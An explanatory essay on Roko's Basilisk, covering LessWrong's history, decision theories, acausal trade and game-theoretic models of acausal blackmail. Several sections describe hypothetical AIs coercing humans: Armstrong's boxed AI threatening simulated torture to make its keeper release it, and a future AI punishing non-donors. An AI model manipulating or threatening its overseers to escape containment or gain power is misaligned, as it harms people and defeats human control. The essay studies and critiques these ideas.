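# Roko's Basilisk, and whether warnings about dangerous AI speed up its development

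## The ideas the thought experiment relies on

Roko's Basilisk is the argument that a sufficiently powerful future artificial intelligence (AI) might punish people who knew that it was possible and did not help to create it. A user named Roko posted the argument to the discussion site LessWrong in July 2010. The punishment would fall above all on those who had thought about the argument, so hearing it would supposedly put a person at risk. The name comes from the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

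A separate claim is that public warnings about catastrophic AI, above all from the companies building AI, can hasten its arrival by attracting money, talent and rivals. In both this claim and Roko's argument, a belief about a future AI gives people a reason to build it. But the claim about warnings depends on how investors and competitors behave, whereas Roko's argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice that LessWrong users were still developing when he wrote.

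### LessWrong and its vocabulary

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded LessWrong in February 2009 as a community blog about reasoning and decision-making. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog written mainly by him and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky had also helped set up the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It studied superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, and how to make its arrival go well for humanity. The institute took donations, and Yudkowsky hoped that some of LessWrong's readers would give to it, so an argument about what donors owe to the future could apply directly to those readers.

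Existential risk was another regular subject on the site. The term covers any risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so it includes the risk of a tyranny that could never be overthrown, even if everyone survived.

Yudkowsky wanted to know what goals people could safely give a superintelligence when they are unsure what they want and their moral views may still improve. He proposed that the AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, a goal he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). For instance, if people asked for a medicine only because they wrongly believed it worked, an AI following CEV would act on their underlying wish for health. According to *Roko's basilisk*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong, Roko was trying to use Yudkowsky's own decision theory to argue against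 CEV.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of information, even true information. Specifications for a dangerous technology can be a hazard to a whole society, and a description that triggers someone's anxiety disorder can be a hazard to that person. The writer David Langford gave "basilisk" its modern sense in "BLIT", a 1988 science fiction story about an image that erases the minds of people who see it. A basilisk in this sense harms anyone who takes it in, even if nobody misuses it. Roko's argument would be a basilisk in the full sense only if it were sound, although an unsound argument can still give people nightmares.

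### The prisoner's dilemma

The decision theory behind the thought experiment starts from a game. Two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect, and they play only once. The results below use the Alignment Forum's payoffs.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $10 each | $0 for you, $15 for the other |
| **You defect** | $15 for you, $0 for the other | $1 each |

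Defecting earns a player $15 instead of $10 if the other player cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other player defects. Defecting therefore dominates cooperating, meaning it pays more whatever the other player does. But if both players reason this way, each gets $1 instead of the $10 each would have gotten if both had cooperated.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best causal effects, ignoring what the act merely indicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss comes up heads, that is evidence that the second will too, but the first toss does not influence the second. In the prisoner's dilemma, let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 10*p* dollars, and defecting is worth 15*p* + (1 −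 *p*) = 14*p* + 1 dollars. Defecting is therefore worth 4*p* + 1 dollars more for any value of *p*.

Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of you. You will both make the same choice, so you get $10 each if you cooperate or $1 each if you defect, and cooperating looks clearly better. A causal decision theorist still defects. The copy is in another room and nothing you do can influence it, so *p* is the same whether you cooperate or defect, and defecting keeps its advantage of 4*p* + 1 dollars. Both copies reason this way, so they both defect and get $1 each.

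The Alignment Forum entry attributes this result to a tacit assumption in CDT that the two choices are independent. That is a critic's description, and a causal decision theorist could fairly object to it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the case, the players know that they think alike. Each accepts that cooperating would be excellent evidence that the other is cooperating too, but denies that such evidence is a reason to act.

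The dispute matters even if the copy is inexact. Suppose the other player matches your choice with probability *q*, and you include this when calculating what each choice is worth. Cooperating is then worth 10*q* and defecting is worth *q* + 15(1 − *q*), or 15 − 14*q*. Cooperating is worth more when *q* is above 62.5 percent. The exact threshold depends on the payoffs, but there is one whenever an agent hopes to gain from its resemblance to another.

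### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known version of the puzzle in 1969 and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who devised it. An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the closed box or take both. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already predicted your choice and left. She put the million in the closed box only if she expected you to take that box alone.

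Suppose first that you treat your choice as evidence about what she predicted. The expected values are:

- Closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Anyone who chooses on this basis follows evidential decision theory (EDT), under which the best act is the one a person would most like to learn they had chosen. With these sums of money, the two options break even when the predictor is 50.05 percent accurate, so this reasoning works even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss.

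The causal decision theorist replies that the choice cannot affect what is in the closed box, because the predictor has already filled it or left it empty. If the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 in either case, and this reasoning is the same even if the predictor is perfect.

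The obvious objection to taking both boxes is that people who take one box tend to get rich and people who take both do not. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. Some add that it would be sensible to train oneself beforehand to take one box, because the training would cause the predictor to fill it, but they still hold that leaving the $1,000 behind is a mistake when the moment comes. Such training is a form of precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an act that one would otherwise have no reason to perform when the time comes.

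Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reject the charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They grant that a problem can be rigged. For example, a predictor could pay only people who always choose the alphabetically first option, and winning there would not show that alphabetical order is a good way to make decisions. But Newcomb's predictor pays anyone who will in fact take one box, regardless of how they reason. This answers the fairness complaint well, but it does not refute the causal theorist's main point that, at the moment of choice, one can take the extra $1,000 without giving anything up.

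### What the logical decision theories have in common

Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory as an alternative to CDT, and the cryptographer Wei Dai developed updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares presented functional decision theory in the 2017 paper, seven years after Roko's post. These three are called logical decision theories, and the Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem* gives their shared principle as "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." An agent who follows this principle treats a decision as the answer to a calculation that may be running in more than one place. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which don't affect each other but must give the same answer to the same sum if both work properly. On this view, you should cooperate with your copy in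 the prisoner's dilemma because it is running your calculation, and take one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor has an accurate model of that calculation in her head.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, express the difference between CDT and functional decision theory with two formulas. Under CDT, an agent picks the action *d* with the highest expected utility E[*U* | do(*D* = *d*), observations]. The "do" means setting the action directly and leaving everything it doesn't cause unchanged. Under functional decision theory, the agent picks the decision rule *r* with the highest E[*U* | do(rule = *r*)]. A change to the rule applies wherever the rule is run or modelled, including in the copy and in the predictor's model of the agent. The second formula also omits the agent's observations. This makes the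 theory "updateless", meaning that the agent chooses a policy for every situation it might meet and follows it whatever it sees.

Functional decision theory does not treat every correlation as a reason to act. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an imaginary world in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion in the arteries causes both cancer and a love of smoking. As evidential decision theory (EDT) is usually read, a person in that world would give up smoking, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional decision theorist would smoke, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning and does not respond to its outcome. A decision can matter in a place its causal effects do not reach only if something there is running the same decision procedure or predicting it.

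Another of their cases, taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit, involves an act that comes too late to do any good. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but she can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy. Once the traveller is safe in the city, paying gains her nothing. Under causal decision theory she would keep the money, so she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her behind. Under functional decision theory she would pay even though the rescue has already happened, and because she is that kind of person, the driver picks her up. She needs no formal precommitment, because she acts as she would have wished to bind herself to act. Roko's future AI would likewise have to use resources on an act that comes after the event it was meant to influence.

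### Acausal trade

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot affect or contact each other, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. Because they rely on prediction, the agents can be in different places or even different centuries. According to LessWrong's *Acausal Trade*, the idea developed out of work by Douglas Hofstadter, who coined the word "superrationality" for cases in which separated players converge on the choice that is best if all of them make it. In one of his games, twenty strangers who cannot confer may each ask for a billion-dollar prize, which is paid only if exactly one of them asks. The best rule for all of them to follow is to ask with a probability of one in twenty, which gives about a 38 percent chance that exactly one person asks.

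Acausal trade extends this to agents that differ from each other and have different goals. In LessWrong's example, one agent needs time to achieve its goals and another needs space. Each may be in a universe rich in the resource that is useful mainly to the other. Both do better on average if each uses its surplus to help the other, and each will do so if it predicts that the other would do the same. Planning to back out doesn't help, because a good enough predictor would foresee that too.

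An agent might predict the other by reading its source code, simulating it, or working out what any powerful agent with certain goals would do. One trader may even live in the other's future. But the trade only works if each can predict the other and the weaker one can offer enough to make it worthwhile for the stronger one.

It is less clear how much the two agents must know about each other. According to the Alignment Forum, timeless decision theory secures cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only if both players are running it and this is common knowledge between them. According to LessWrong's entry, however, an agent can trade with a partner whose existence it only estimates to be probable. But a looser estimate makes the two decisions less likely to match, and under the payoffs given earlier, cooperating is the worse choice if the chance of a match is below 62.5 percent. This matters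 for Roko's argument, which uses the mechanism that lets a promise work between agents who never meet to make a threat work instead. The agents in his argument are a human and a machine that nobody has built yet, which are far from being copies of each other.

### How much support these theories have

CDT has more support than its rivals among academic decision theorists, although the best evidence is indirect because the polls concern Newcomb's problem, not the theories themselves. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020, and PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that 39 percent of 1,071 respondents leaned towards two boxes and 31 percent towards one. The gap was wider among 48 decision theorists, of whom 73 percent favoured two boxes and 21 percent one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a blog post whose author thinks the specialists "astonishingly wrong".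 Since people who accept EDT also take one box, the share of specialists who accept a logical decision theory is probably well below 21 percent. Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein gathered the polls they could find, and *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* reports that groups outside professional philosophy mostly split more evenly, with a lean towards one box.

The logical theories are also unfinished. To apply functional decision theory, an agent has to ask what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different answer from the one it does give. Logic determines that answer, so the question is like asking what the world would be like if 6,288 plus 1,048 did not equal 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and call this the main drawback of their theory relative to CDT. They consider the difficulty technical, and point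 out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible. Updateless decision theory also still lacks a full formal statement. Nobody can yet use any of these theories to calculate what a superintelligence and a human who has heard of it should each do.

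## What Roko argued in July 2010

Roko's argument was informal and did not attempt such a calculation. Its core is one paragraph of a longer post, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", which he published on 23 July. The post is about how people who give money to reduce existential risk could bear the personal cost of giving. Yudkowsky soon deleted it, but copies survive. LessWrong's entry on the basilisk and RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a mocking account on a wiki run by sceptics, both quote the post at length.

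### Armstrong's posts on AI threats

LessWrong's readers had already seen the idea of an AI that controls people through threats. On 2 February 2010, Stuart Armstrong, another contributor, published "The AI in a box boxes you". The "box" is a computer cut off from the outside world, and a human keeper decides whether to let the AI out. Yudkowsky had earlier run five role-playing experiments in which one person played the AI and tried to persuade the keeper to release it. The keepers had to listen for at least two hours, according to LessWrong's *AI boxing (containment)*.

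In Armstrong's scenario, the AI threatens to create and torture a huge number of simulations of the keeper unless the keeper lets it out. It adds that the keeper may be one of the simulations. If it runs a million of them, and each has exactly the keeper's experiences, the keeper has one chance in 1,000,001 of being the person outside the box. Roko did not use this argument, and his donors, unlike Armstrong's keeper, are not talking to an AI that already exists.

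In March, Armstrong published *The Blackmail Equation*, which describes a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at a Singularity Institute workshop. In the model, a baron and a countess have had an affair, and the baron wants money to keep quiet. Revealing the affair would lower each one's utility, a measure of how good an outcome is for someone, by 100 units. If the countess pays, she loses 10 units and the baron gains 10. The baron picks one of four policies, and the countess works out which one he picked and chooses her best reply.

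| The baron's policy | The countess's best reply | Baron's result | Countess's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet whatever she does | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal whatever she does | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Reveal only if she pays | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal only if she doesn't pay | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The last policy is blackmail. It is the baron's best choice, even though carrying out the threat would hurt him as much as her, because she pays and he never has to carry it out. Armstrong's baron could also vow to burn down his own palace and be no worse off, since she would still pay. But the model works only if he can credibly commit himself and she treats his policy as a fact she cannot change. One commenter asked what would stop her from committing never to respond to blackmail.

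RationalWiki traces the idea of acausal blackmail to this post. Acausal blackmail is a threat that works only because the target predicts the threatener's policy, with no message or causal influence passing between them. Armstrong did not use the term, but he restated his model for two AIs that exchange source code. The countess can then read the baron's policy in his code, so he doesn't have to announce it. Roko's version involves neither an announcement nor an exchange of code, and the blackmailer does not exist yet.

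Roko probably did not come up with the idea alone. According to RationalWiki, people at the Singularity Institute, where Roko was an intern, were already discussing something like it by July 2010.

### The altruist's burden

On 22 July, the day before the famous post, Roko published "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden". In it, he argued that people who give money or time to reduce existential risk make the whole sacrifice themselves while everyone shares the benefit, and that their families may resent this. He wrote that "someone vitally important in the existential risks movement" had come under pressure from a partner to do less for the sake of their relationship. In RationalWiki's summary, partners had threatened to leave donors who gave away too much of a couple's money, but the sentence it quotes in support does not mention money.

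The next day's post offered solutions to this problem. Roko was therefore writing for people who already believed in the cause and felt torn about how much they owed it. The threat he described would put them under more pressure.

### The threat to donors

Roko began by supposing that humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence, an outcome he called a "positive singularity", and that a single AI built to carry out CEV runs the world. He wrote that even this AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but gave less than 100 percent of their disposable income. He reasoned that people who foresaw the punishment would give more, and that their money would make a good outcome more likely.

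The AI would exist only after these donations, so Roko had to assume that it was what he called an "acausal decision-maker". An AI that followed CDT would see no point in punishing people, because punishment could no longer change what they had given. An AI that followed a logical decision theory might punish them anyway, for the same reason that the rescued traveller in the desert pays her driver.

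It is less obvious why a benevolent AI would want donations badly enough to torture people for them. LessWrong's entry explains that a highly moral AI would want to exist as soon as possible. RationalWiki adds that more than 150,000 people die every day, many of whom such an AI could have saved. At that rate, about 55 million people would die during a year's delay. But in the central paragraph, Roko wrote about making a good outcome more likely, not about making it happen sooner.

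On his assumptions, the chance matters far more than the date. When a commenter suggested that even one in a billion was too high a probability for such an AI, Roko replied, according to RationalWiki, that 10⁵⁰ lives were at stake. A number that large can only refer to future generations. Raising the chance that they exist by one percentage point would be worth 10⁴⁸ lives, so 55 million is negligible in comparison.

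This kind of arithmetic explains why Roko called the punishment unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarianism judges acts by their effect on total welfare, so it could favour tormenting a few thousand donors if that made humanity even slightly more likely to survive. But CEV is a different standard, because people who knew more and thought better might not want anyone tortured, whatever the total. Roko also had to assume that humanity's considered wishes would be utilitarian on this point. He wrote only that CEV "might" act this way, and did not claim to have established that assumption.

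In Roko's scenario, the AI would punish only some people. The future would be one of "fun and plenty" for people who had ignored existential risk, and "a living hell" for many of those who had worked to reduce it, "say, the least generous half". A threat cannot influence people who do not know about it, so an AI that punished only to influence behaviour would have no reason to punish them.

The figure of one half is harder to reconcile with the demand for all of a donor's disposable income. Hardly anyone gives that much, so an AI that enforced the demand would punish nearly every donor. If it instead punished the less generous half, donors could escape only by giving more than others, and half of them would suffer however much they all gave. Roko probably meant the figure as a rough guess, but he still expected many donors to fall short, so his AI would have to carry out its threat on a large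 scale, which Armstrong's baron never has to do.

Roko then applied the argument to his readers. A donor who took the threat seriously might give more to be safe, but Roko wrote that the AI would be even more likely to want to punish someone who was "thinking like that". According to LessWrong's entry, the threat depends on a person modelling the AI's reasoning, and people who have thought about the argument have a better chance of doing so. If so, reading the post puts a person in more danger.

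Some commenters complained that Roko had done this to them. Another, jimrandomh, noticed the resemblance to the image in Langford's "BLIT". A user called cousin_it was the first to write "Roko's basilisk", in February 2011.

Roko expected readers to object that nobody would take the threat seriously enough to act on it. He answered that one person at the Singularity Institute had been so worried that they had "terrible nightmares". The nightmares are evidence that the idea could frighten someone who already shared most of its assumptions. But for the threat to work, people would have to give more money, and a frightened donor might just as easily stop giving and try to forget the subject.

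### The lottery ticket

Roko's way out relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in its own branch of the universe. Yudkowsky had argued on LessWrong that the interpretation is clearly correct, so many of Roko's readers knew it well. Roko reasoned that if they bought a lottery ticket, some version of them in some branch would win.

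Roko proposed that donors buy a ticket and precommit to giving all the winnings to AI research. This would count as keeping their side of the bargain with the AI. Donors could then spend the rest of their income on their families, which would solve the problem he had raised the day before. The commitment is essential because a winner would otherwise have good reason to keep the money. The scheme also involved acausal trade with AIs in other branches that do not share human values. When a commenter asked Roko whether he was actually doing all this, he answered "sure".

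A ticket is certain to win in some branch only if quantum events affect either the draw or the choice of numbers. A buyer could ensure this by picking the numbers with a quantum random number generator.

The AI's reason for accepting the deal is less clear. Suppose a $1 ticket has one chance in 100 million of winning $50 million. Many-worlds gives branches weights that match the ordinary probabilities, so the winning branches have one hundred-millionth of the total weight. Averaged over all branches, the ticket raises 50 cents for AI research, whereas donating the dollar directly raises a dollar. An AI that wanted to increase its chances of existing would prefer the direct donation, and would prefer the donor's whole income even more.

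The trick looks better if one large gift can do something that many small gifts can't, such as pay for an entire research project. Then $50 million in one branch could be worth more than a dollar in each of 100 million branches. But the donor would still be offering the AI far less than the 100 percent it supposedly demanded. The AI would spare the donor from punishment only if it gave a great deal of weight to the donor winning in some branch, and very little to how rarely that happens.

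### What Roko concluded

Roko thought the danger was a reason not to build this kind of AI. The clearest evidence is an exchange in the comments below the post, which Rob Bensinger (2015) quotes in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. A commenter, Gerard, pointed out that threats of torture would not bring in more money and would instead produce a "bloodthirsty pitchfork-wielding mob" at the gates of the Singularity Institute. Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He suggested replacing CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers" ("x-risk" means existential risk).

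Roko wanted people to give a superintelligence a goal that ruled out this kind of punishment. He did not oppose superintelligence in general. He argued that CEV is supposed to serve human values, but an AI that followed it might torture people who had tried to protect humanity, so CEV must be the wrong goal.

Gerard's objection to this argument is more serious than Roko's reply suggests. The AI would have a reason to threaten donors only if the threat made them more helpful. If they would turn against the project instead, an AI good enough at prediction would foresee this and have no reason to make the threat. By siding with the mob, Roko endorsed a reaction that would remove the danger he was warning about. He could still say that not everyone would join the mob, and that choosing a different goal for the AI would be safer than relying on people's defiance.

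Roko left LessWrong after the deletion and removed his other posts and comments. He came back briefly in December 2010 to say that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas". He also regretted the link that had first led him to think about transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. He was still worried, and put the probability of the harm he had in mind at around one in 500. By 2020 he had changed his mind. He compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God in case God exists, and said that both fail because there are many possible gods, or AIs, and they might want opposite things.

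### How the popular version differs

The threat Roko described applied to potential donors who knew about existential risk but did not give enough money to reduce it. In his account, knowing about the argument made punishment more likely, but he did not present it as the offence. In the broader popular version, an all-powerful AI will punish anyone who has heard of it and did not help to build it. A character in the television comedy *Silicon Valley* gives this as his reason for agreeing to work on an AI project in a 2018 episode.

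Later accounts also changed the punishment. RationalWiki describes an AI that tortures simulations of people who may have died centuries earlier, and attributes the simulations to Roko's post. The recent essay *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* adds the usual justification, that a perfect copy of your mind would essentially be you. But Roko does not mention simulations in his central paragraph. He wrote there about the fate of "current existential risk reducers" after the singularity, which reads most naturally as a threat to people who live to see it. If so, the central threat does not depend on whether a copy of a person is the same person, although many later objections focus on that question.

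Roko was writing about the AI that the Singularity Institute hoped to build, and he claimed that the institute's own supporters might suffer if its plan succeeded. A cruel AI would have been no argument against CEV, because everyone on LessWrong already wanted to avoid creating one. Popular writers also tend to make the AI vindictive. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* compares the basilisk to Pascal's wager and describes both as bets on "a vengeful Almighty".

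The retellings change Roko's conclusion the most. Bensinger quotes Business Insider's moral, "You better help the robots make the world a better place", and a similar summary from the website Outer Places. Both turn Roko's warning into a demand for obedience. Bensinger traces the mistake to confusing a conditional with an argument. "If we build this AI, it will punish people who don't donate" can be a reason to donate or a reason not to build the AI, and Roko meant it as the latter.

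Bensinger was defending LessWrong against its critics, but Roko's comments support him. The misreading is still understandable. Roko's post described a threat and then a way to satisfy it with little sacrifice, and he spelled out his proposal to replace CEV only in the comments. Someone who read only the post could easily have taken it as advice on how to appease the AI.

Bensinger also wrote that the sites accusing people of using the argument to raise money never gave an example. There is now at least one, an anonymous web page called *What is Roko's basilisk*. It urges readers to donate to AI research and to copy its text onto social media, on the grounds that the basilisk is more likely to exist if more people know about it. The page is undated, and it may well be a joke, since its appeal ends with "All hail the basilisk".

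## How a threat could work without any causal contact

Roko left the mechanism of his threat mostly implicit. LessWrong users later explained it using an example of two agents who live at different times. Alice, who lives first, decides whether to leave a large sum of money for Bob, an AI that nobody has built yet. Bob's program will do things Alice likes if she left the money and things she dislikes if she did not.

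Suppose Alice has a complete copy of this program and is certain that someone will one day run it. By reading it, she can predict how Bob will treat her if she pays and if she doesn't. That prediction gives her the same reason to pay as a blackmailer's letter would, even though Bob has not sent her a message and could not have.

*The Hour I First Believed*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes how two players in separate rooms could strike a bargain without any information leaving either room. Each has a perfect simulation of the other's brain and can propose a deal to it to see whether the other player would accept the deal and stick to it. Alice could question her copy of Bob in the same way to learn what he demands. But unlike the players in the essay, who both want their deal, she would be better off if she had never looked.

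Alice affects Bob causally, since her money helps to create him and he can read the records she leaves behind. The threat is still acausal because nothing Bob does can affect her.

So Alice could follow CDT and still give in. If she believes that Bob will punish her unless she pays, paying is the right choice under CDT, just as it is with a parking fine. Bob does need an unusual decision theory, as Roko assumed. If Bob followed CDT, Alice would see from his program that he wouldn't punish her, and she would keep her money.

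### What has to be true

Real people do not have Bob's program and cannot be certain that he will exist. For the threat to work on them as it works on Alice, all of these conditions must hold:

1. Alice thinks it likely enough that Bob will exist.
2. She can predict his policy in enough detail to know what he would punish.
3. Bob can find out what she did and why.
4. His treatment of her depends on her choice.
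5. He carries out the punishment, although it gains him nothing by then.
6. She cares about the punishment.
7. She gives in to threats of this kind.

Some of these conditions concern Bob, but Alice can act only on her beliefs about him. She might give in because she wrongly believed that he would punish her, even if no blackmailer ever existed.

The second condition is hard to meet. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay on free will and prediction, considers whether computer science rules such predictions out. Predicting an agent may take as much computing power as the agent uses to make its choices, but the essay points out that this does not prevent one agent from predicting another. Alice's problem is practical, since a human has far less computing power than a superintelligence and could not work through Bob's program step by step.

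*Acausal Normalcy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that agents could write arguments or proofs about each other instead of running simulations. This would avoid an endless regress in which Alice simulates Bob, who simulates Alice simulating Bob. It might also take less work, because a proof about one feature of a program can be short even if the program is huge. A programmer can prove that a chess program never makes an illegal move without knowing which moves it will make. But the programmer can study the chess program, while Alice could only guess what kind of AI people might eventually build.

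Bob also has to know whom to punish. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat must be tied to visible actions, not intentions. A donation is visible, but Bob must also know what the donor was thinking, because he has no reason to threaten people who never thought about him. Someone who privately considered Roko's argument and someone who never heard of it might leave identical records.

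Schelling added that a threat loses force if its limits are vague, because the person threatened will realise that both sides would later prefer to decide she had not crossed the line. The limits in Roko's threat were vague, since his two descriptions of the donors who would be punished don't match.

The fourth condition means that Bob must spare people who comply. The economist Roger Myerson (2018) writes in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* that the force of a threat is proportional to the chance of being punished for defying it minus the chance of being punished anyway. An AI that tormented everyone would therefore give Alice no reason to comply. Myerson also thinks that powerful countries find it especially hard to convince others that they will show restraint, and an AI that ruled the world would be more powerful than any country.

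### When Alice would comply

A simple model shows how these conditions combine. Its numbers are illustrations and not estimates. Let *c* be what complying costs Alice, *p* the chance that Bob exists, *q* the chance that he follows through if he exists and she refused, and *D* the harm he would do to her. Refusing then exposes her to an expected harm of *p* × *q* × *D*, so she complies if

*c* < *p* × *q* × *D*.

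Suppose that *c* is 10, *p* is 0.1 and *D* is 1,000. If Alice thinks the chance that Bob would follow through, *q*, is 0.5, her expected harm from refusing is 50, so she complies and loses 10 instead. If she thinks *q* is 0.01, the expected harm is only 1, and she refuses. She is indifferent when *q* is 0.1.

This assumes that Bob never punishes anyone who complied. If he might, Myerson's subtraction applies, and *q* becomes the difference between the two chances.

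| Chance that Bob punishes Alice if she refuses | Chance that he punishes her if she complies | Expected harm she avoids by complying | What she does when complying costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | Complies |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 | Refuses |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 5 | Refuses |

A worse punishment could make up for a low *q*. When *q* is 0.01, Alice would comply if the harm were above 10,000. Schelling thought that no threat is too large to deter, since a successful threat never has to be carried out, except when it is so large that nobody believes it. If making the punishment ten times worse also makes Bob ten times less likely to inflict it, the expected harm stays the same. Whether an enormous harm should influence Alice's decision when *p* itself is tiny is a separate question.

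The model also treats *q* as fixed. That is reasonable if Bob would punish refusers whatever they were like. But he might threaten only people who would give in, and then *q* would be lower for an Alice disposed to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on these grounds that a functional decision theorist would not pay a blackmailer who can predict her.

### When the policy would pay for Bob

Now take Bob's side. Suppose that each person who complies is worth 100 to him and each punishment costs him 5. Let *s* be the share of people who comply because of the threat, and suppose he punishes everyone else. Judged in advance, the policy pays if

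100*s* > 5(1 − *s*),

which is true when *s* is above about 4.8 percent. Among 1,000 people, for example, if 10 percent comply, Bob gains 10,000 and spends 4,500 on punishing the other 900. If only 2 percent comply, he gains 2,000 and spends 4,900.

The threshold is low because each punishment costs Bob little in this example. But *s* includes only people who give because of the threat, not those who would have given anyway. The threat might also drive donors away, as Gerard warned when he predicted a mob with pitchforks. If, among 1,000 people, the threat persuades 10 percent to give but deters another 8 percent who would have given, Bob's net gain in donations is only 2,000, while the punishments cost him 4,500.

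Once Bob exists, however, Alice and everyone else have already given or not given, so each punishment would lose Bob 5 and gain him nothing. In the example where 10 percent comply, he could spare all 900 refusers, save 4,500 and keep every donation. He does best if people expect the punishment but he never inflicts it. If Alice realises this, her estimate of *q* falls, and she has less reason to give.

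Alice's and Bob's choices also depend on each other. Suppose everyone has the same costs and beliefs as Alice. If they all think that *q* is above 0.1, they all comply, and Bob never has to punish anyone. If they all think it is below 0.1, nobody complies, and a policy of punishment would cost him 5 per person without gaining him anything. Both sets of expectations are self-consistent, and the model doesn't favour either. An ordinary blackmailer can make people expect punishment by threatening them openly and proving that he means it.

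### How ordinary threats become credible

Schelling distinguished threats from warnings. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, because she would want to call them anyway. If she says that she will shoot him, she is making a threat, because she would rather not do it even if he ignored her. Someone who makes a threat has no incentive to carry it out, before or after the event, but does have an incentive to commit to it in advance, because the threat may then succeed and never have to be carried out.

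They can do this by staking their reputation on following through, or by handing the decision to an agent whose salary depends on doing so. A driver can go so fast that he can't stop, which forces the other driver to give way. In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014), Branislav Slantchev sorts such methods into reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk.

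The other side has to know about the commitment before it chooses. *Gauthier on Deterrence* (2010), a paper on the philosopher David Gauthier's views, describes a nation that tells its rival it intends to retaliate if attacked, in order to raise the rival's estimate of the chance of retaliation. That chance corresponds to *q* in Alice's calculation, which she has to estimate without such help from Bob.

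Reputation can also give a blackmailer a reason to follow through after a threat has failed. Myerson thinks it can be the main reason threats are credible, because a country that doesn't respond to one provocation may face more of them. In Roko's scenario, however, Bob already exists and runs the world. He no longer needs donations to bring himself into existence, so he would gain nothing by making an example of Alice.

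Schelling also discussed defences against threats. The best is to act before the other side makes its threat, because it then has neither a reason nor a commitment to retaliate. Another is to be out of reach, since a kidnapper can't expect a ransom if he can't contact the victim's family. Alice has both defences, because she acts before Bob exists and he has no way to contact her. Roko's argument works only if she gives up the second defence by working out Bob's demand for herself, which is why merely hearing the argument was supposed to be dangerous.

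### Whether a good agent can make a terrible threat

Unlike most of Schelling's threateners, Bob is supposed to be good. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) imagined a similar threatener, a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because its enemy would probably discover a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. But the intention to retaliate would probably prevent the attack, and then nobody would be harmed. Kavka concluded that it can be right to intend an act that would be wrong to perform.

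Kavka argued that a rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention, because it knows it would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. He later invented a puzzle that isolates the difficulty. A billionaire will give you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You would have the money by morning, so by the afternoon you would have no reason to drink. If you know this at midnight, it is hard to see how you can intend to drink.

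Gauthier held that drinking the toxin would be rational, because you are better off if you commit to drinking it and get the money. Bob needs a similar justification for punishing Alice. Functional decision theory might provide one, since it judges a decision partly by how it affects other people's predictions. But if Kavka is right, a rational and benevolent Bob could not even intend to punish her.

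Kavka considered three ways around the problem. The nation could give control of the weapons to people eager for revenge or to a machine that retaliates automatically, or its leaders could try to change their values until they were willing to retaliate. The machine is the most relevant to Bob. If Bob's designers programmed him to punish people who didn't donate, and announced it, they would be making an ordinary threat, which people alive today could hear and respond to. Roko instead imagined that a benevolent AI would adopt the policy on its own.

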